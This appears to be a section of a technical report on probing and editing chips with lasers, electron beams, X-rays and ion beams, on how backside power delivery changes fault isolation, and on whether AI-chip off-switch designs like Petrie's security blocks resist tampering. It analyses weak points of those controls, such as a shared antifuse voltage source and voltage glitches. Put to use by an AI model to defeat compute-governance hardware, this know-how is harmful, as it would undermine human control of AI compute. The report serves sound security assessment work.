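In 2021 Intel published a paper on using its electron beam to read both logic and memory. The engineers were working on Intel's own chips and had the design files, so this was a demonstration of the tool, not an attack. It still showed that an electron beam could read stored values on chips with FinFETs.

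*Electron Beam Probing* (Varshney, Xi and colleagues, 2023) promoted the method for security analysis of chips below 7 nm. According to SemiWiki, the beam gives 20 times the resolution of optical probing.

*Comparative Study of E-beam and Optical Probing Approaches in Attacking the ICs* (Amini, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods, but on a 180 nm programmable chip. The team read test signals and did not try to extract a secret. Optical methods had trouble with signals that switched 100,000 times a second or less, while the electron beam worked at every speed tested. The electron beam's ability to read slow signals could help an attacker, because a stored key or a licence counter may change rarely or not at all.

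Other researchers made it easier to find where on a chip to attack. In *Modulation to the Rescue*, Saß, Krachenfels and colleagues (2023) used laser and thermal imaging to locate groups of circuits in an Intel H610, a 14 nm support chip that contains the company's root of trust (the part that other security functions depend on). They estimated that an attacker would need 111 days to try every position on the die once. Their method reduced the area to search by about 90 to 98 per cent, which would shorten the search to between 2 and 11 days. They did not extract a secret. Kiyan, Renkes and colleagues (2024) studied how optical probing of the scan path could expose sensitive data.

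To image a chip's stored values with a laser, an attacker has to stop the chip's clock, and many secure chips wipe their secrets if they detect this. In the newest laser result, *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) found that a rapid drop in supply voltage can freeze a chip before its tamper sensors react, while its memory keeps its contents. They recovered secret bits from frozen 28 nm FPGAs, partly by laser imaging. Foundries were already producing 3 nm chips by then.

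In October 2026, *E-beam Probing for Hardware Security Assessment of Data Leakage in Microcontrollers* reported that an electron beam had extracted data from a microcontroller's flash memory by reading nearby signal lines while the chip ran. The beam could capture an event that happened only once, so the method did not depend on repetition, which a chip can be designed to prevent. Manufacturers rarely build flash memory into chips made on processes finer than 28 nm, so this chip was probably an old one too.

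Researchers have also begun to study packages that hold several dies, as AI chips do. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (Deric, Mitard and colleagues, 2024) examines how exposed such packages are.

### How far the attacked chips were behind

The last column of the table gives the number of years between the first volume production on the target's process node and the publication of the attack. The figures are approximate because companies reached the same node at different times.

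| Year | Work | Target and node | Tool | What it obtained | Leading node | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Skorobogatov, in *Tamper Resistance* | Microcontroller, about 900 nm | Laser | Memory contents | 130 nm | About 15 |
| 2016 | Lohrke and colleagues | FPGA, 60 nm | Optical probing | Secret data from a test design | 14 nm | 11 |
| 2017 | Tajik and colleagues | FPGA, 28 nm | Optical probing | Decrypted bitstream | 10 nm | 6 |
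| 2018 | Lohrke and colleagues | FPGA, 20 nm | Laser stimulation | 256-bit key | 7 nm | 4 |
| 2018 | Skorobogatov | Smartcard, 800 nm | Needles, laser cutter | Memory contents | 7 nm | About 30 |
| 2020 | *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* | FPGA, 60 nm | Laser imaging | Full keys despite masking | 5 nm | 15 |
| 2021 | Krachenfels and colleagues | FPGAs, 20 and 60 nm; microcontroller, 180 nm | Laser stimulation and imaging | Keys, without the layout | 5 nm | 7, 16 and 22 |
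| 2023 | Saß and colleagues | Intel support chip, 14 nm | Laser and thermal imaging | Location of circuits | 3 nm | 9 |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | Programmable chip, 180 nm | Electron beam, laser | Test signals | 3 nm | 25 |
| 2025 | Mitard and colleagues | FPGA, 28 nm | Laser imaging | Secret bits | 3 nm | 14 |

The lag was smallest in 2018, at 4 years, on a key memory with unusually large cells. It has since grown for attacks that recovered a secret, because researchers went back to 20, 28 and 60 nm chips while foundries moved on to 3 nm.

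### Why researchers attack old chips

Technical difficulty can't account for all of the lag, because most of these experiments stopped well short of what the tools could do. Mitard and colleagues had a microscope with a best numerical aperture of 0.76 and used light of 1.3 µm. By the usual formula, that resolves

R ≈ 0.61 × 1300 / 0.76 ≈ 1,040 nm

This is about the same as in Tajik and colleagues' experiment eight years earlier, and five times as coarse as what a solid immersion lens had achieved by 2004. If researchers had been struggling to resolve small features, they would probably have used the better lens.

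Researchers chose their targets largely for convenience. Amini and colleagues picked their 180 nm chip because it was cheap and widely available and had larger structures. FPGAs suit academic work because researchers can load their own key and check whether they read it correctly. Some also come in flip-chip packages that leave the silicon exposed. A paper about a new method has to show that the method works, and repeating the demonstration on a more expensive chip would cost money and add little. This probably explains why researchers attacked older process nodes after 2018 than they had before.

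Access to tools mattered most for the expensive methods. In 2005 Skorobogatov wrote that academic researchers had very limited funding compared with industrial and government laboratories, and gave this as the main reason for concentrating on cheaper laser methods. The Cambridge group borrowed a focused ion beam from the university's materials scientists, and the pay-TV company NDS and the chipmaker Hitachi helped pay for other equipment. Lasers are now easier to get. Krachenfels and colleagues cite a laser stimulation setup that costs around $100,000, and laboratories rent out better ones.

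Electron-beam probers made for advanced chips are less common in universities, and Amini and colleagues used a general-purpose electron microscope instead. Access to such tools will probably improve while a chip is in use, so a chip sold today may have to resist tools that become available several years from now. According to a 2019 article in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, an attacker can acquire a state-of-the-art ion beam more easily than designers can keep the protection on a given node up to date.

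Secrecy is the hardest explanation to assess. Skorobogatov wrote that a laboratory able to spend millions of dollars on an attack would be unlikely to give away the results, and that such laboratories usually work with or for governments and large chipmakers. Published attacks therefore show only the minimum that attackers can do. They don't show how much more a state laboratory can do, and the lack of a published attack on a 3 nm chip is only weak evidence that nobody has managed one.

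Choice of targets and limited budgets probably explain most of the lag in the laser experiments, but the same experiments might still have failed on newer chips. Only one experiment in the table, by Saß and colleagues, used a chip with FinFETs, and it only located circuits. Difficulty may therefore have become the main obstacle on chips slightly newer than those in the published attacks.

### Doubts about dense logic

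*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (Tan, Karri and colleagues, 2020) argued that this is what happens. The paper defended logic locking, in which a designer adds gates that make a chip give wrong results unless it holds a secret key. This is meant to stop a foundry from copying the design or selling extra chips. Critics had shown on a 28 nm FPGA that laser probing could reveal such a key. The paper's many co-authors included two specialists from IBM, which pioneered reading chips by their light emission, so at least some of the people making the argument knew the tools.

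Tan and colleagues gave two reasons why the 28 nm result might not carry over to newer chips. At 7 nm and below, each bright spot in a laser image would contain a cluster of gates, even with a solid immersion lens, and an attacker would find the pattern very hard or impossible to interpret. Light emission has the same problem, because new transistors emit most strongly at a wavelength of about 1.8 µm, which gives a spot of roughly 370 nm with a numerical aperture of 3.

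The attacker also has to know where to look. Test engineers can use failing test patterns to guide their search, but an attacker is looking for the few gates that use a locking key, which can be anywhere in a large area of irregular logic. Designers can make the search harder by packing these gates tightly or by using silicon with added impurities that absorb infrared light.

Ravikumar and colleagues later took measurements on a 7 nm chip that supported the point about resolution. But Tan and colleagues themselves cited earlier work in which researchers read the contents of 14 nm memory, and memory is easier to read than logic because its cells repeat in a regular pattern.

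Finding where to look on a chip has become easier. Krachenfels and colleagues' networks found the key without a layout, and Saß and colleagues showed how to rule out most of a large die. *Physical attacks through the chip backside* (2021), a review of two decades of this work, set out to correct "wrong beliefs" about the complexity of such attacks. However, automated analysis needs a training chip on which the attacker can set the key. The owner of a data centre has plenty of chips of the same model, but if the manufacturer programs a different secret key into each one and never discloses the keys, the owner has no known keys to train the software with.

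Automation also can't recover details that are missing from the image, but an attacker might not need many of them. Reading a stored bit only requires telling apart two states of a whole cell. The 7 nm cell that Ravikumar and colleagues examined measured 670 by 480 nm, the area of about ten laser spots. The two states of a storage cell that size might look different even when the individual transistors blur together. No published attack has tested this on a 7 nm chip.

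The electron beam solves the resolution problem better. In Amini and colleagues' experiment, the beam drew its signal from an area about 35 nm across, smaller than the 48 nm gate pitch of TSMC's N3E process, and they did not need to adjust the microscope for its best resolution. Impurities that absorb infrared light would not help the defender, because the attacker removes the silicon above the target.

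That preparation is risky because very thin silicon conducts heat away poorly, and an AI chip uses hundreds of watts. Thinning the whole die would also be slow and expensive, so Amini and colleagues recommend using optical methods to locate a small area and opening only that. An attacker with an electron beam may therefore still need optical methods to decide where to open the chip.

No published experiment has combined three steps on a recent secure chip: finding an unknown circuit among FinFETs, exposing it while the chip still holds its key, and reading the key without the design files. Chipmakers have done the last two on their own products, but they had the design files. It is unknown how often an outsider would succeed or how many chips they would ruin in the attempt.

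## Backside power blocks the light and the tools are rebuilt, 2021 to 2026

Infrared lasers and cameras can reach a chip's transistors from behind only if nothing but silicon is in the way, and backside power delivery puts metal there. Intel announced its version, PowerVia, in 2021, and engineers have since developed several ways to find faults without light. Intel now makes such chips in volume, so these methods and the chips' test data have been good enough for volume production. But only an electron beam can read signals from single wires and transistors as lasers did, and someone first has to cut a hole through the wiring.

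### Metal on both sides of the transistors

To make a PowerVia chip, Intel first builds the transistors and then the signal wiring above them, as on any other chip. It bonds a blank carrier wafer to the top of the wiring, turns everything over and polishes the original silicon down almost to the transistors. It then builds the power wiring on the polished surface, in what Ben Sell, a vice-president at Intel, describes as a few thick layers of metal. The carrier stays on permanently because too little of the original silicon remains to keep the chip rigid (Smith, 2023, *Intel Details PowerVia Chipmaking Tech*).

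Chipmakers accept the extra steps because power reaches the transistors by a shorter route. Power supplied from the front loses voltage as it passes through 15 or more layers of wiring, and designers try to keep the loss within 10 per cent, according to the Belgian research centre imec. The backside-power test chip in Intel's *PowerVia Test Shows Industry-Leading Performance* had over 30 per cent less voltage droop and ran 6 per cent faster.

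In the finished package, the power wiring faces down towards the solder bumps and the carrier faces up towards the heat sink. Removing the heat sink still exposes bare silicon, but that silicon is the carrier. Infrared light passes through the carrier, but the signal wiring blocks it before it reaches the transistors. From the other side, the package and the power wiring block it. The wiring on both sides also blocks the faint light that the transistors emit, so photon emission analysis fails along with optical probing.

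Light can still reach the transistors in chips without backside power. For example, IBM engineers had a paper on laser imaging of gate-all-around devices in the October 2026 conference session *Die Level Fault Isolation I*, organised by ASM International (2026).

### A test chip with planted bugs

In May 2023, an industry roadmap article in Electronic Device Failure Analysis warned that PowerVia and similar designs would restrict access through the back of the chip. Critical tools for fault isolation, circuit edit and finding root causes depended on that access, and there was hardly any known alternative. In August, another roadmap article in the same publication added that engineers might no longer be able to nanoprobe a single isolated transistor in chips with buried power rails, a related design that sinks the power lines into the silicon.

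Intel had already made progress by then. In June 2023 it described Blue Sky Creek, a test chip based on a processor core from its Meteor Lake PC chips. Intel combined PowerVia with the proven FinFETs of its Intel 4 process to isolate the effects of the new power wiring. The designers also put deliberate errors into the chip without telling the test team, which found them. Sell said that debugging was "probably the hardest thing to figure out" about backside power, and Intel's engineers called the debug times "acceptable".

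The hidden errors made this a fairer test than one in which engineers know where to look, but Intel's announcement did not give the number of errors, the time each search took or the instruments used. Blue Sky Creek also lacked the gate-all-around transistors that Intel planned to combine with PowerVia in its products.

Chip designers that depend on foundries were also preparing. Chambers of Nvidia wrote in Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2024) that backside power would make laser probing harder and increase the need for electron-beam and X-ray methods. That October, Chambers gave a talk on failure analysis and AI at the field's main conference (*ISTFA Keynote*, Chambers, 2024). In slides for a later talk, which cite papers from the 2025 conference, Chambers wrote that fault isolation was "in the process of being re-invented". The slides list electron-beam probing, lock-in thermography,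 thermal laser stimulation and focused X-rays as the most promising techniques.

### Electron beams through cut holes

Intel had built its own electron-beam prober by 2020, before it needed one for backside power. *E-Beaming Probing and E-beam-Assisted Devices Alteration* (Huening, Tong and colleagues, October 2024) presented two uses of an electron beam on PowerVia chips. Engineers can read signals with it or use it to disturb the circuit, as laser stimulation does. Two of the authors worked for Thermo Fisher Scientific and the rest for Intel.

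A year later, *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) described Intel's full procedure for such chips, which combined new probes, new ways of preparing samples and better electrical diagnosis. Intel used it to improve yield. The next day, *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025) showed electron-beam probing of a device made with A16, TSMC's process with backside power. One of its three authors was from Thermo Fisher, so both foundries worked with the same toolmaker. Thermo Fisher's *A new era in fault localization* now advertises the company's prober for defects hidden by backside power wiring.

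Chambers expects electron-beam probing to replace laser probing only partly. Engineers can work from either side of the transistors, and each side has its own difficulties.

To read a wire from the front, analysts remove the carrier and cut a small hole down to the wire with a focused ion beam. The hole must not break any wire the test needs. Thermo Fisher Scientific says the electron beam can pass through the wiring to the transistors, but *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) describes a direct line of sight as necessary. According to the paper, most high-performance chips are likely to have more than ten layers of signal wiring, with most local connections in the lowest layers, so few places will have a clear path.

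The depth of the wiring affects how wide the hole has to be. A chip's wiring can be anywhere from a few micrometres to 10 µm thick. EAG Laboratories, the circuit-edit service, can cut holes about 20 times as deep as they are wide. At that ratio, a hole through 5 µm of wiring would be

5,000 nm / 20 = 250 nm

wide, or nearly eight times the 32 nm pitch of 18A's finest wires. The operator can cut in stages to make the hole narrower at the bottom, but has to find room for it in the layers above.

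Engineers can often choose where to cut, because a fault usually disturbs many wires further along the circuit. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points* proposes using the chip's test-design data and simulation to find the best place to cut. At least two of its authors, Arpan Bhattacherjee and Rudolf Schlangen, work for Nvidia, according to the programme of the *52nd International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2026). The access points that Chambers wants designers to add would give engineers more choice. An attacker without the design files would find it much harder to choose a spot.

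From the back, the beam is precise enough to show whether a single transistor is on or off. But engineers first have to free the underside of the die from its package and give the chip new connections so it can still run. Then they have to open the power wiring without cutting off power to the circuit they want to study. Chambers expects this kind of access to be much more difficult and limited, because vital connections may be in the way.

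Schlangen has worked on this problem for two decades. A 2006 paper by Schlangen and others, cited in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, covers electron-beam probing through trenches in the back of a chip. Schlangen did that research in Christian Boit's group in Berlin, which ASM International's *Design for Analysis* (2026) credits with the first successful backside electron-beam probing of transistors. The sample had no power wiring on the back.

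The beam also gives a clearer signal from metal than from silicon. With a beam current of 400 picoamperes and one microsecond per pixel, Electronic Device Failure Analysis reported in 2023, the noise is equivalent to 140 millivolts on metal and 320 on silicon. To see a signal change, the engineer compares two images, which multiplies the noise by √2. For a change of 1 volt, the signal-to-noise ratios are therefore

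metal: 1 / (√2 × 0.14) ≈ 5

silicon: 1 / (√2 × 0.32) ≈ 2

Averaging reduces noise in proportion to the square root of the time spent, so an engineer needs about five times as long on silicon as on metal to get an equally clear result. This is a reason to work from the front, where the targets are metal wires.

### Speed, vacuum and cooling

Recording a fast signal with an electron beam took anywhere from seconds to many minutes in 2023, because the instrument took only one sample each time the test pattern ran. The total time is

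T = N · M · t

where N is the number of points in the waveform, M is the number of beam pulses averaged at each point and t is the length of the test pattern. With 200 points, 300 pulses per point and a pattern lasting 2 milliseconds, one waveform takes two minutes. A search may require dozens of waveforms.

Toolmakers are trying to shorten this. The October 2026 conference included a paper on electron-beam probing with "video-rate waveform acquisitions". According to ISTFA, its authors included James Vickers of Thermo Fisher and Schlangen.

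Heat is a further problem for AI chips. In a vacuum, no air can carry heat away, and the engineer can't put a heat sink on the surface that the beam has to reach. Chambers's slides show a planned setup that attaches the tester, the test board, the chip and a cooling layer to the vacuum chamber, but the hardware and the procedure for using it were still under development. Some faults appear only when the chip is under heavy load, so with poor cooling the engineer couldn't find them even if the beam had a clear path.

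### Following the heat

Metal blocks infrared light from a transistor, but it conducts heat well. In lock-in thermography, engineers switch a circuit on and off at a fixed frequency while a heat-sensitive camera watches the surface. Software keeps only the temperature changes at that frequency, which removes most of the background. A short circuit then shows up as a warm patch.

*Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) describes how engineers found a fault in a block of programmable logic on a 2 nm chip with backside power. They connected the tester directly to the thermography system, ran a customised pattern, and located the fault by its heat. They then removed the power wiring from the back to reach the transistors.

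Heat spreads as it travels, which blurs the image. Norimichi Chinone and Shimpei Tominaga of the instrument maker Hamamatsu described the limits in Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025). A temperature wave fades over a characteristic distance

l = √(κ / (π·f·ρ·c))

where f is the switching frequency, and κ, ρ and c are the material's thermal conductivity, density and specific heat. Faster switching shortens the distance. This sharpens the image, but less of the heat from a deep fault reaches the surface.

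| Switching frequency | Distance in silicon | Distance in silicon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 540 µm | 52 µm |
| 1 kHz | 170 µm | 16 µm |
| 10 kHz | 54 µm | 5.2 µm |
| 100 kHz | 17 µm | 1.6 µm |

The heat also arrives late, by z/l radians for a fault at depth z, so engineers can estimate the depth from the delay. A fault switched at 1 kHz under 8 µm of silicon dioxide, an insulator used between a chip's wires, would appear half a radian late, or about 8 per cent of a cycle.

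Cameras are too slow for much more than 1 kHz. That suits thick stacks of dies better than wiring a few micrometres thick, for which Chinone and Tominaga recommend 10 to 100 kHz. Heat-sensitive cameras also use long wavelengths. At 4 µm, with a numerical aperture of 0.9, the usual formula gives a resolution of

R ≈ 0.61 × 4,000 / 0.9 ≈ 2,700 nm

Lasers can work at the higher frequencies. In thermal laser stimulation, the laser can heat the metal at the surface, and the heat then spreads down to the defect. According to Chambers, this works less well the further the target is from the surface. Thermo-reflectance instead uses a laser to measure how the surface's reflectance changes as the circuit heats itself. The change is only 10 to 50 parts per million per degree for aluminium and copper. Chinone and Tominaga demonstrated the method on an aluminium wire 8 µm wide, a far easier target than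 a transistor under a stack of power wiring.

Lasers also remain useful on the test structures that foundries use to develop a process. Kristof Jacobs of imec described in Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026) how to find breaks in long chains of connections, including chains of the vertical plugs that carry power from the back. Jacobs removes the silicon above the chain and scans the chain with a 405 nm laser through an oil-immersion lens with a numerical aperture of 1.4. The theoretical resolution is 176 nm, which is coarser than the 120 nm spacing of the closest plugs imec plans. The lens has to come within 100 µm of the chip, where it would hit the needles that supply the current, so Jacobs adds thin metal strips to move the contacts to the edge. A foundry can leave such a test structure accessible, but a finished processor has layers of wiring on top.

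### Focused X-rays

X-rays pass through metal and silicon, so engineers can aim them at transistors without opening a hole. The X-rays leave trapped charge in the transistors' insulating layers and change how fast the circuit switches. As with a laser scanned over a running chip, this can change the result of a borderline test and show which area is sensitive.

Three Intel engineers tested the method on a gate-all-around chip with backside power in *X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors* (Oh, Wang and von Haartman, 2026). They first measured how X-rays slowed simple circuits and found that the effect accumulated with dose. They then scanned a faulty chip with a beam about 1.6 µm wide, in steps of 1 µm and 0.25 µm. They traced the fault to particular cells in the scan chain by calculating where the response changed most steeply, and the final spot was less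 than a micrometre across. Laser heating pointed to the same area, so thermal methods still worked on this chip.

The main drawback is that most of the disturbance persists after the beam moves on, whereas the effect of a laser fades. An engineer who rescans an area is therefore measuring a chip that earlier scans have changed. Chambers shows scans of one area from four directions, which may help separate the fault's position from the effect of the accumulated dose. The test also must be done inside a shielded box.

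The next table compares these methods with the 50 nm gate pitch of Intel's 18A. The laser figure is the spot size that Ravikumar and colleagues used on a 7 nm chip.

| Method | Beam width or resolution | Gates covered in a row | Can it record a signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared laser, without backside power | 183 nm | 3.7 | Yes |
| Electron beam | Under 20 nm | Under 0.4 | Yes, with access to the wire or transistor |
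| Focused X-rays | 1,600 nm | 32 | No |
| Lock-in thermography | About 2,700 nm | 54 | No |

An engineer can use heat and X-rays to find roughly where a fault is, which may be enough to decide where to cut the chip open. An attacker could also use them to narrow a search, but would still need an electron beam or a needle to read a key.

### Terahertz pulses and diagnosis software

In terahertz reflectometry, the pulse-timing method that Nvidia used on its faulty circuit board, the distance to a break is

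d = v·t / 2

where v is the speed of the pulse and t is the time it takes to travel there and back. At half the speed of light, a timing error of 0.1 picoseconds shifts the result by about 7.5 µm. That is accurate enough to find a bad connection in a package, but covers 150 gates at 18A's pitch.

Engineers have used electro-optical terahertz pulse reflectometry (EOTPR) mostly on chip packages. *Recent Developments in EOTPR Towards a Fully Automated Tool* (White, Alton and colleagues, 2025) presents two cases where it located a fault inside a die, and suggests using it for chips with backside power. The pulse has to enter through a connection that engineers can reach, so the method suits power lines and external signal lines better than the wires between two transistors.

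Diagnosis software needs no physical access beyond the tester's connections. Siemens' *Chain diagnosis improvements for the age of backside power* promotes three new techniques for locating faults in scan chains, arguing that backside power has made physical fault isolation extremely difficult. Ma, recently a senior Intel executive, argued in *International Roadmap for Failure Analysis (IRFA) Keynote* (2026) that backside power and stacked dies make decades of backside-probing methods obsolete and that the industry urgently needs "probeless techniques".

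If chipmakers found most faults from test data, they would have less reason to pay for better probes, and the tools available to attackers might improve more slowly. So far, chipmakers are still developing probes. Intel's 2025 procedure includes new probes as well as better diagnosis, and Nvidia continues to work on electron-beam methods.

### Stacked dies

Some AI accelerators already have transistors beneath other dies. AMD's Raja Swaminathan wrote in Electronic Device Failure Analysis that AMD's MI300 and MI355 accelerators combine stacked dies with dies placed side by side, and are made in high volume. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use, can be 700 µm thick. An infrared laser aimed at a lower die has to get past the wiring of the die above, even if neither die has backside power.

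Methods that pass through metal become more useful when backside power blocks the light, but they also become slower. Oh and colleagues used X-rays to disturb a working lower die through a realistic stack, but had to keep the beam on each spot for longer to get a similar response. Thermography can detect heat through a thick stack if the circuit switches slowly, but the image is blurrier.

The connections between dies are hard to test because engineers often cannot reach them from the package. Test programs may show that a connection has failed without showing where. In *EOTPR Fine Pitch Probing for Die-to-Die Interconnect Failure Analysis*, Zee, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used terahertz reflectometry with finely spaced probes to locate such defects. Nvidia engineers have also cut into a package and sent a terahertz pulse in from the side to find a defect between a processor and its memory.

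A panel at the 2025 conference discussed how to see into complex stacks. Qin and Johnson (2026), in *A Summary of the ISTFA 2025 Panel Discussion*, wrote that the move to multi-die packages had caused a crisis in reliability and failure analysis. One proposal was to measure the magnetic fields produced by currents inside the stack and use them to calculate where the currents flow. In simulations, this method located faults in three dimensions to less than a micrometre, but no working instrument existed yet.

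### Chips in production and remaining gaps

Intel uses 18A for Panther Lake, a family of PC processors, according to Wccftech's *Intel’s “BSPDN” Power-Delivery Method on 18A Is a Major Technical Win*. The article reports doubts about whether other companies will order 18A chips in large numbers, partly because backside power requires them to design chips differently. TSMC had A16 devices to probe by November 2025. None of the conference abstracts on backside power from 2024 to 2026 names an AI accelerator as the sample, but Nvidia's work on the problem suggests the company expects to need to debug such chips.

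Engineers found replacements sooner than in the past. Intel's team found the planted bugs in Blue Sky Creek before the company sold any chips with backside power. By contrast, Intel published its electron-beam results for 14 nm FinFETs four years after that process reached the market.

Chambers aimed to match the success rate and speed of optical fault isolation, which implies that the new methods, though they existed before production, still fell short. Neither Intel nor TSMC has published a success rate for them. The 2026 conference organisers, writing in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, were still asking the field to agree on standard ways to debug chips with backside power.

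Circuit edit has received less attention than fault finding. In the 2026 work on access holes, the ion beam clears a path for the electron beam and must leave the circuit working unchanged. An operator editing the circuit from the back can no longer reach every transistor through bare silicon, because the power wiring is now there. From the front, the operator has to remove the carrier and work down through the signal layers. Those layers are somewhat less crowded than before. The finest wires on Intel's test chip were 36 nm apart, compared with 30 nm on the ordinary version of the same process.

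## AI chip proposals that count on small features, 2024 to 2026

People who design governed AI chips mostly mention feature size in passing, and they don't all make the same claim about it. Small features could make an attack impossible, or they could slow it down because the attacker needs longer to find the right circuit and more attempts to change it. They could also make the attack too expensive to repeat on the thousands of chips a large AI project needs.

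O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has both the ability and the budget to tamper with it. They call it tamper-resistant if tampering is beyond the budget of some attackers but not all. By the first definition, a chip can be tamper-proof even if some tools can defeat it, as long as no relevant attacker can afford the attack.

### An off-switch in thousands of places

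James Petrie, a co-author of O'Gara and colleagues' report, has proposed an off-switch that explicitly relies on small features. His earlier proposal, from 2024, would build the off-switch into firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip's basic functions. That version would use security features AI chips already have, but an attacker might defeat it at a single point. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead spreads the off-switch over thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in every chip.

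Each block performs a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right according to one bit of the data's address. The block also keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a 128-bit random number and sends it to the licence provider, probably through the chip's owner. The provider signs a licence for that number with a private key. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and adds to the allowance if the signature is genuine. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working. An old licence can't be reused because its signature is for an earlier random number.

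The chip turns itself off unless someone keeps renewing its permission. Petrie chose this design because an "off" signal might never reach a chip that its owner has hidden and disconnected from the internet.

A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for each block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

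10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

Small features help the defender here simply by letting more transistors fit on a chip. The IBM mainframe processor that Kash and Tsang imaged in the 1990s had a little over 7 million transistors, enough for about 175 such blocks if the chip held nothing else.

The main design also stores no secret on the chip, since the key it uses is public. Probing tools have kept up with new processes better than circuit edit has, but probing this design would show only how the circuit works, and an attacker has to change the circuit to unlock the chip. Petrie also suggests adding blocks that hold secret keys, in case somebody breaks the public-key method. A probe could read those keys, so Petrie would give each block a different one.

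### Six defences against physical tampering

Petrie lists six defences against editing the chip with a focused ion beam or a similar tool, but doesn't say how far each one depends on feature size. Only two depend on it directly.

| Defence | Effect on the attacker | Role of small features |
|---|---|---|
| Features of processes below 7 nm | Most common ion-beam tools are too coarse | Direct |
| Thousands of separate blocks | Each chip needs thousands of precise edits | Make the blocks cheap |
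| Security transistors next to the essential ones | An edit may break the function the attacker wants to use | Direct |
| Redundancy inside each block, such as several counters | One edit per block is not enough | Make the redundancy cheap |
| Blocks in places that are hard to reach, such as a logic layer in a memory stack | The attacker has to get through other parts first | None |
| A secure enclosure | The attacker has to open it first | None |

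The number of blocks probably protects the chip more than the size of its features does. Suppose that each edit succeeds with probability p, that successes are independent, and that a failed edit ruins the function beside it. The chance of unlocking all n blocks on a chip is then

pⁿ

Niles and Kee reported success rates of just over 90 per cent on 65 and 40 nm chips. At 90 per cent, an attacker who had to edit 1,000 blocks would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁶ chance of succeeding on all of them. If 99.9 per cent of edits succeeded, the chance would be 37 per cent with 1,000 blocks and about 0.005 per cent with 10,000. Smaller features lower the success rate of each edit, but an attacker would almost certainly fail against 10,000 blocks even with a success rate far above any that a laboratory has published.

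The attacker may not need to get past every block, though. Petrie writes in one place that they would have to, and in another that disabling the majority would be enough. Nvidia sells the H100 with 12 of its 144 blocks of computing cores switched off, so a chip can work with some parts disabled if something routes the work around them.

Attackers could also target something the blocks share. One of Petrie's variants counts licences with antifuses, tiny switches that a high voltage sets permanently. Several blocks would probably share the source of that voltage, and Petrie concedes that an attacker might disable it, which would stop the counters and might let the same licence work repeatedly. Cutting one supply line in a coarse upper layer is much easier than making thousands of edits among the finest wires. The main design avoids this weakness by using random numbers instead of a counter.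 A sudden change in the supply voltage can also reach many blocks at once, so Petrie proposes that they check their licences at random times.

### What the 14 nm study can support

Petrie claims that advanced processes, such as those below 7 nm, have features too small for most common ion-beam editing tools, such as gallium beams, to resolve. Petrie's only source for this is a 2016 paper by Scheffler and colleagues on beam placement and control at the 14 nm node, published before foundries were selling 7 nm chips. The paper supports the view that ion-beam editing was already difficult at 14 nm, but it can't show what ion beams can do on chips two or three generations newer.

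Petrie doesn't cite Livengood and Tan, whose comparison of shrinking chips with slowly improving beams supports Petrie's argument better. But Livengood and Tan also hoped that new ion sources would make circuit edit possible below the 10 nm node.

The word "resolution" can also mislead, because the beam is finer than the wires on any current chip but the hole it cuts is not. According to Greenzweig, Drezner and colleagues in *Focused ion beam nano-trench shape dependence on target material*, the finest structure an operator has to make in an edit is a via, a vertical connection through the insulator to one of the thinnest wires, and its sides must not stick out past the edges of that wire.

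The next table therefore compares the figures for gallium machines with the width of the finest wires, taken as half the metal pitch. The last three columns are in wire widths.

| Process | Finest wire | Beam resolution (4–5 nm) | Placement accuracy (20 nm) | Smallest hole (100 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 20 nm | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5 |
| TSMC N5 | 14 nm | 0.3 | 1.4 | 7 |
| TSMC N3E | 11.5 nm | 0.4 | 1.7 | 9 |

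By these figures, an ordinary gallium machine can't make a via that fits one of the finest wires at 7 nm or below. This is a useful defence, but narrower than Petrie's wording suggests, because the operator can still cut a signal where it runs through a coarser layer.

Designers can keep the operator from attacking the connection in a coarser layer by putting the security transistors right beside the essential ones, as Petrie recommends. A short wire in the lowest layer can then join the two. The operator would have to work where the wires are finest, or come through the back of the chip and risk damaging the neighbouring transistors. This placement makes the claim about feature size much stronger.

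Circuit edit is also still in use and improving. *An Introduction to the FIB as a Microchip Circuit Edit Tool* (2025), a conference tutorial, presents it as a well-established but highly specialised technique that engineers need because design software keeps missing wiring mistakes and logic errors. Thermo Fisher Scientific points out that backside power delivery adds to the demand, because engineers must open such chips with an ion beam before they can probe the wiring. Chipmakers therefore have a new reason to buy more precise machines.

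### Whether physics rules out editing

Some people in online discussions of on-chip off-switches go further than Petrie. They mistake the process name "5 nm" for a measurement and argue that transistors on a 5 nm chip are close to the size of atoms, so no improvement in equipment will ever allow anyone to edit them. The finest wires on such a chip are about 14 nm wide, some 70 times the 0.2 nm these commenters give for a silicon atom.

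The reply to this argument also contains mistakes. It places the H100 on TSMC's 3 nm process, but Nvidia uses 4N, a version of TSMC's 5 nm technology, so the chip's wires are somewhat coarser than those of a 3 nm chip. It also puts the limit for gallium edits at about 7 nm and for helium edits at 1 to 2 nm, but those figures are close to the widths of the beams, and a finished edit is many times wider.

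Livengood and Tan reported that helium beams had produced images with a resolution below 0.5 nm and had cut structures smaller than 10 nm in gold, graphene and other thin films. A chip's wiring is a much thicker target, with many layers of metal and insulator. In 2016 Greenzweig and colleagues welcomed the new, finer beams but warned that circuit edit also required, for example, an image clear enough for the operator to see when to stop.

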